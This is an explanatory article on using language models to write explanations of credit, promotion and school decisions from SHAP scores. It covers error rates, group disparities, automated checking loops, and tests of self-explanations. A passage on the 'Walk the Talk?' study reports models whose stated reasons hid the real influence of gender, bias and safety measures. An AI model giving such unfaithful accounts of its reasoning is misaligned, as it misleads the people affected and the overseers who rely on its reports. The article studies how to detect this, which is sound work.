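In 86% of the direction errors, the language model presented a feature that had helped the person as a reason for the unfavourable decision, much as phi-2 did with the income. The two small models did this with more than half of the helpful features, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so with 3%.

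Some of the errors came from prior expectations. In the promotion data, having one to five years of work experience counted in the employee's favour every time. GPT-4o mini wrote that it counted against the employee in 37 of 39 cases, on the grounds that longer experience goes with stability and commitment.

The models also made errors when they had nothing bad to report. In a third of the school cases, all three of the largest scores pointed towards passing, but the students still had to take remedial classes because the researchers had set the threshold at a 10% predicted risk of failing. Both Mistral models then invented problems, telling students who had never failed a class things like "your record shows you've faced challenges in the past". GPT-4o mini sometimes misstated facts from the promotion data, telling employees with outside job offers that they had received few.

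A template would have printed three favourable reasons for an unfavourable decision, and the student would rightly have been puzzled. The three features don't explain the decision, but the fluent version hides this.

Errors like these can affect one group more than another even when the model doesn't use group membership. In the promotion data, 53% of women and 26% of men had one to five years of experience. GPT-4o mini therefore got the direction of the most important feature right for 37% of women and 70% of men. The same error affected younger employees more than older ones. To test whether the stated age was the cause, Van den Bulck and colleagues labelled the younger employees as older and kept everything else the same. Accuracy hardly changed (34% before, 32% after).

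None of the 19 statistically significant disparities in accuracy involved Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1, which made few errors. Both models still treated groups differently in other ways. When the prompt disclosed race and gender, Claude Sonnet 4.6 assured 38% of non-white law school applicants and 12% of white ones that these had played no part in the decision. The assurance used up some of the 250 words, and texts that contained it covered fewer of the applicant's other features. GPT-4.1 wrote slightly less positively to boys than to girls. When the prompt left out such characteristics, neither model showed a significant difference between groups, although a small one could easily go undetected in samples of 100 people.

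### Checking the text after writing

Because the scores are available, a program can check a text before anyone receives it. Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, have a second language model read the text and list the rank, direction and value it gives for each feature. A simple rule compares the list with the score table:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{|J|}\sum_{j \in J}\delta(x_j, x_j^*).$$

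Here $x_j$ is the claim about feature $j$ in the text, $x_j^*$ is the entry in the table, and $\delta$ is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. $J$ contains only the features for which the text includes a claim of that kind. If a text mentions four features and gives values for three, and two of those values are right, its value agreement is ⅔. A vague phrase such as "many absences" is neither right nor wrong. Swapping two features in the order of importance counts as two errors.

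The second model, GPT-4o, found errors in all 60 texts that Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues had generated from scrambled tables. It also flagged 8 of 60 texts written by members of the research team, of which seven contained real mistakes or ambiguous wording and one was a false alarm. Overall, people were no more accurate than the language models. They got about 97% of directions right, compared with 96% to nearly 100% for the four models.

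Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues also reversed all the signs in the tables before giving them to the language models. Models that followed these tables should have matched the true signs only about 4% of the time, but they did so 15% to 31% of the time, so they had evidently changed some of the signs back. This error was most common for a student's past failures, where the reversed table implied that failing classes had helped. These changes happened to restore the true signs, but the models had no way to check that. If a credit model does treat a long credit history as a risk, as in the simulation by Sudjianto and Burakov, the explanation should report that sign even though it seems odd.

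He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, turned the check into a loop:

1. A language model lists the claims in the text.
2. A fixed rule compares them with the score table and reports any errors.
3. The writer revises the text, and the process starts again.

The experiment began with 100 texts by an older DeepSeek model, about 30 of which contained at least one error. In the first version of the loop, the writer received only the name of the wrong feature and the type of error (rank, sign or value). In the second, it also received instructions for correcting the error. In the third, another language model added suggestions for making the text flow better. The next table shows how many texts still had errors after two revisions.

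| Model used throughout the loop | Error reports only | With instructions | With instructions and style suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 9 | 28 |
| GPT-5 | 6 | 9 | 25 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 14 | 5 | 21 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 21 | 8 | 47 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 23 | 13 | 28 |

The best version reduced the number of faulty texts by 90%. Instructions helped the three weaker performers a lot. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 could usually work out the correction from the score table in their prompt.

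The style suggestions did harm with every model. Some grouped similar factors, which changed the order of importance, and others reversed a factor's effect so that it sounded more sensible. A company that asks for both smooth and accurate text should therefore run the accuracy check last.

Some of the remaining errors were false alarms. If a text calls one factor's effect "slight" and another's "minor", even a careful reader can't tell which mattered more. When five models voted on what the text claimed, only one faulty text remained in the best version. With DeepSeek-V3.2, voting sometimes made the results worse, because the other models read the texts less accurately than DeepSeek-V3.2 did.

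The figures could also be too optimistic. The reader that reports errors to the writer also does the final count, so an error it overlooks is neither corrected nor counted. He and Martens did not look for such errors, partly because GPT-4o had missed none in the earlier test with scrambled tables. But scrambling produces large errors, and subtle ones may be easier to miss.

The check also covers only what is in the score table. One applicant in the study by Van den Bulck and colleagues had asked for a 48-month loan. Claude Sonnet 4.6's explanation got every value, direction and rank right. It then advised her to ask for a loan closer to 18 months, which it called the most impactful step. The prompt included a request for advice, but nobody had run the credit model with an 18-month loan to see whether the decision would change.

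Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tried to detect unreasonable claims of this kind with perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a language model finds a piece of text. Perplexity rose in 42 of 47 cases when they deliberately made a single sentence less reasonable. It did not reliably rise for the claims that models made when explaining reversed tables, probably because a false claim can sound natural if it is well written.

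### Prose or template

A template copies names and values from the table and can copy directions too, so they are correct whenever the table is. It takes almost no compute to run, but someone has to write it.

A language model is also cheap. At the prices in the table of writers, 250 words from Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost about a quarter of a cent, plus the cost of processing the prompt. Checking and revising would multiply that several times, but the total would still be small compared with the cost of handling a loan application.

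Errors are the bigger problem. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the wrong direction for 1.4% of features. If a lender sent 100,000 letters with three features in each, between 1,400 and 4,200 letters would contain at least one error, depending on how many errors fell in the same letter. Checking would remove most of these errors, but US law requires accurate reasons in every refusal notice.

Pratama and Tseng recommend a sensible compromise in which a program checks that the text names only features from the prompt, gives each the right direction and includes the most important one. If the text fails, the lender sends a template instead. Phi-2's text would have failed all three checks. Automating them still requires a reliable way to identify what each sentence claims before comparing the claim with a score.

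Readability is the main argument for using a language model, but fluent rewriting can lose useful detail, as it did in Hong and Roth's prediction test. A template can offer some of the advantages of prose. For example, it can add "compared with an average of 18 months among approved applicants" without any risk of inventing a reason.

### Copying a ranking and guessing one

A language model that explains another model's decisions depends entirely on the scores it receives. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk*, tested three commercial language models with and without these scores. They trained a logistic regression and a model made of decision trees on 24 features of past loans. The language models then had to rank the features by importance for 500 loans.

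When the prompt contained the correct ranking of features, the models copied it perfectly in 2,999 of 3,000 attempts. The one error changed "2 Years" to "2 Months" in "Number of Delinquencies in Past 2 Years". The task required only a list, so the result doesn't contradict the errors that other researchers found in prose. It suggests that errors arise when a model has to explain why a feature mattered.

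When the language models were not given the ranking, they had to name the four most important features using the loan's details, its outcome and the predicted risk. Four features picked at random would overlap with the correct four by 17% on average.

| Language model | Logistic regression, no examples | Logistic regression, two examples | Decision trees, no examples | Decision trees, two examples |
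|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 20% | 52% | 21% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6% | 42% | 23% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7% | 18% | 10% | 20% |

Two of the models did worse than chance on the logistic regression, so they must have been choosing features that the regression tended to rank low. The ranking method may be partly responsible, because it multiplies each feature's value by its coefficient and so measures the feature against a value of zero. Unless the data were centred first, a feature could rank highly just because its values are always large. A credit expert would more likely name whatever was unusual about the applicant.

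Geng and colleagues conclude that language models should present scores and not replace them. The experiment supports this for cases where a language model explains a separate model, whose workings it cannot access. It does not show how well a language model can explain its own decisions.

### Self-explanations compared with SHAP

SHAP can still produce scores when a language model makes the decision. In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) gave three small models 21 facts about a loan and asked for the probability of repayment. None predicted repayment as well as a conventional model trained on the data.

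A program computed the scores by replacing the loan's facts step by step with those of five typical borrowers. It made the replacements in four random orders, each requiring 22 versions of the loan per typical borrower, so one loan took about 4 × 22 × 5 = 440 model runs. Explaining 250 loans took about 110,000 runs per model.

AlMarri and colleagues compared these scores with what the models claimed about each feature. The claims often matched the scores, as with the loan's credit rating. All three models claimed that the debt-to-income ratio counts against repayment. But for Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, the SHAP scores at high ratios were positive, as if more debt made repayment more likely. AlMarri and colleagues take such mismatches as a sign that self-explanations don't always reflect how the model decides.

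The researchers, though, gave each model only a feature's name and asked whether its impact on the application would be positive, negative or neutral, so the claims didn't explain particular decisions. Gemma 2 could have answered from general knowledge about lending and then treated the 250 loans differently. That mismatch would still be a useful warning to a lender, but it doesn't show that Gemma 2's explanation of any one loan was false.

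A self-explanation about a single loan could also disagree with SHAP and still be true. Suppose a model's estimate depends on the debt-to-income ratio as follows, with everything else held constant (the figures are invented).

| Debt-to-income ratio | Estimated probability of repayment |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.70 |
| 20% | 0.60 |
| 30% | 0.65 |

Suppose an applicant has a debt ratio of 30% and a score of 0.65. With the typical borrower's ratio of 20%, she would have scored 0.60, so the SHAP value for her ratio is 0.65 − 0.60 = 0.05, and the ratio appears to have helped her. The language model writes that her debt counted against her, which is also true when the comparison is with a ratio of 10%, because she would then have scored 0.70.

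Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem applies here too, so a lender that wants to know whether less debt would have helped the applicant should rerun the model with a lower ratio. Using only four random orders also adds sampling error to the scores.

Agreement with SHAP is also weak evidence that a language model's explanation reflects how it reached its answer. Any language model has learned that lenders treat high debt as a risk, so its explanation will probably cite the debt ratio whether or not the ratio affected the answer.

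### Testing stated reasons by changing the facts

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) test self-explanations by changing the input. In their opening example, GPT-3.5 chose between two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman with different strengths. It preferred the woman in 74% of 100 trials. Its explanations cited the applicants' traits and skills 85% of the time, their ages 62% of the time and their genders never. The researchers then swapped the genders and left everything else unchanged. GPT-3.5 preferred the other applicant, now the woman, 70% of the time, and its explanations still never mentioned gender.

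They call a piece of information such as gender or age a concept, and measure its causal effect by how much the distribution of answers shifts when the concept changes:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v \in V}\sum_y P_v(y)\,\ln\frac{P_v(y)}{P(y)}.$$

Here $P(y)$ is the probability of answer $y$ to the original question, $P_v(y)$ is its probability after the concept takes the new value $v$, and $V$ is the set of new values. For the gender swap, the effect is

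$$0.70\,\ln\frac{0.70}{0.26} + 0.30\,\ln\frac{0.30}{0.74} = 0.42.$$

An effect of zero means the answers did not shift. The researchers also calculate how often the explanations imply that each concept mattered, averaged over the original and altered questions. The faithfulness score is the correlation between these frequencies and the effects. In this table, the effects of age and of traits and skills are invented.

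| Concept | Causal effect | Share of explanations that cite it |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.42 | 0% |
| Age | 0.05 | 67% |
| Traits and skills | 0.10 | 84% |

The correlation is −0.95, close to the worst possible value of −1, because the explanations never mention the concept with by far the largest effect. The table is more useful than the score, since an employer can see from it that this model shouldn't be used to compare men with women.

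Matton and colleagues apply the test to whole datasets by having another language model identify the concepts in each question and rewrite the question with one concept changed or removed. Estimating each concept's effect reliably would normally take many answers to every version of the question. Matton and colleagues need fewer because they assume that similar concepts, such as all those describing a person's identity, have effects of similar size throughout a dataset.

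The study tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old models. On questions designed to reveal social bias, some explanations hid the influence of bias, and all three models gave explanations that hid the influence of safety measures. On medical questions, the models made misleading claims about which evidence had affected their answers.

This is more direct evidence than a comparison with SHAP, because it tests the effect of a stated change. It still depends on the rewriting model changing only one thing. The score also doesn't measure direction. An explanation would get credit for citing an applicant's age even if it said her age had counted against her when it had helped her. Comparing the claimed direction with the shift in the answers could catch this.

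### Training models to agree with their scores

In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni and colleagues try to improve self-explanations through training. They compute attribution scores for the same prompt twice, once for the model's answer and once for the explanation it then writes. If the same words in the prompt matter most for both, the two rankings of the words by score are highly correlated.

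They used these correlations to rank different explanations of the same answer, then trained models on pairs of these explanations with direct preference optimisation. This method makes the better-ranked explanation more likely and the worse-ranked one less likely. The correlations rose without a loss of accuracy on the questions, and the improvement carried over to other subjects. Training the models only to imitate the better explanations did not produce comparable gains.

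The correlation measures which words an explanation depends on, not whether its claims are true. "Her income lowered the risk" and "Her income raised the risk" could both depend mainly on the income figure in the prompt, and so get nearly the same ranking. Training could therefore teach a model to discuss the right facts but still get their effects wrong, as phi-2 did with the applicant's income. Changing the income and rerunning the model would show which explanation is correct.
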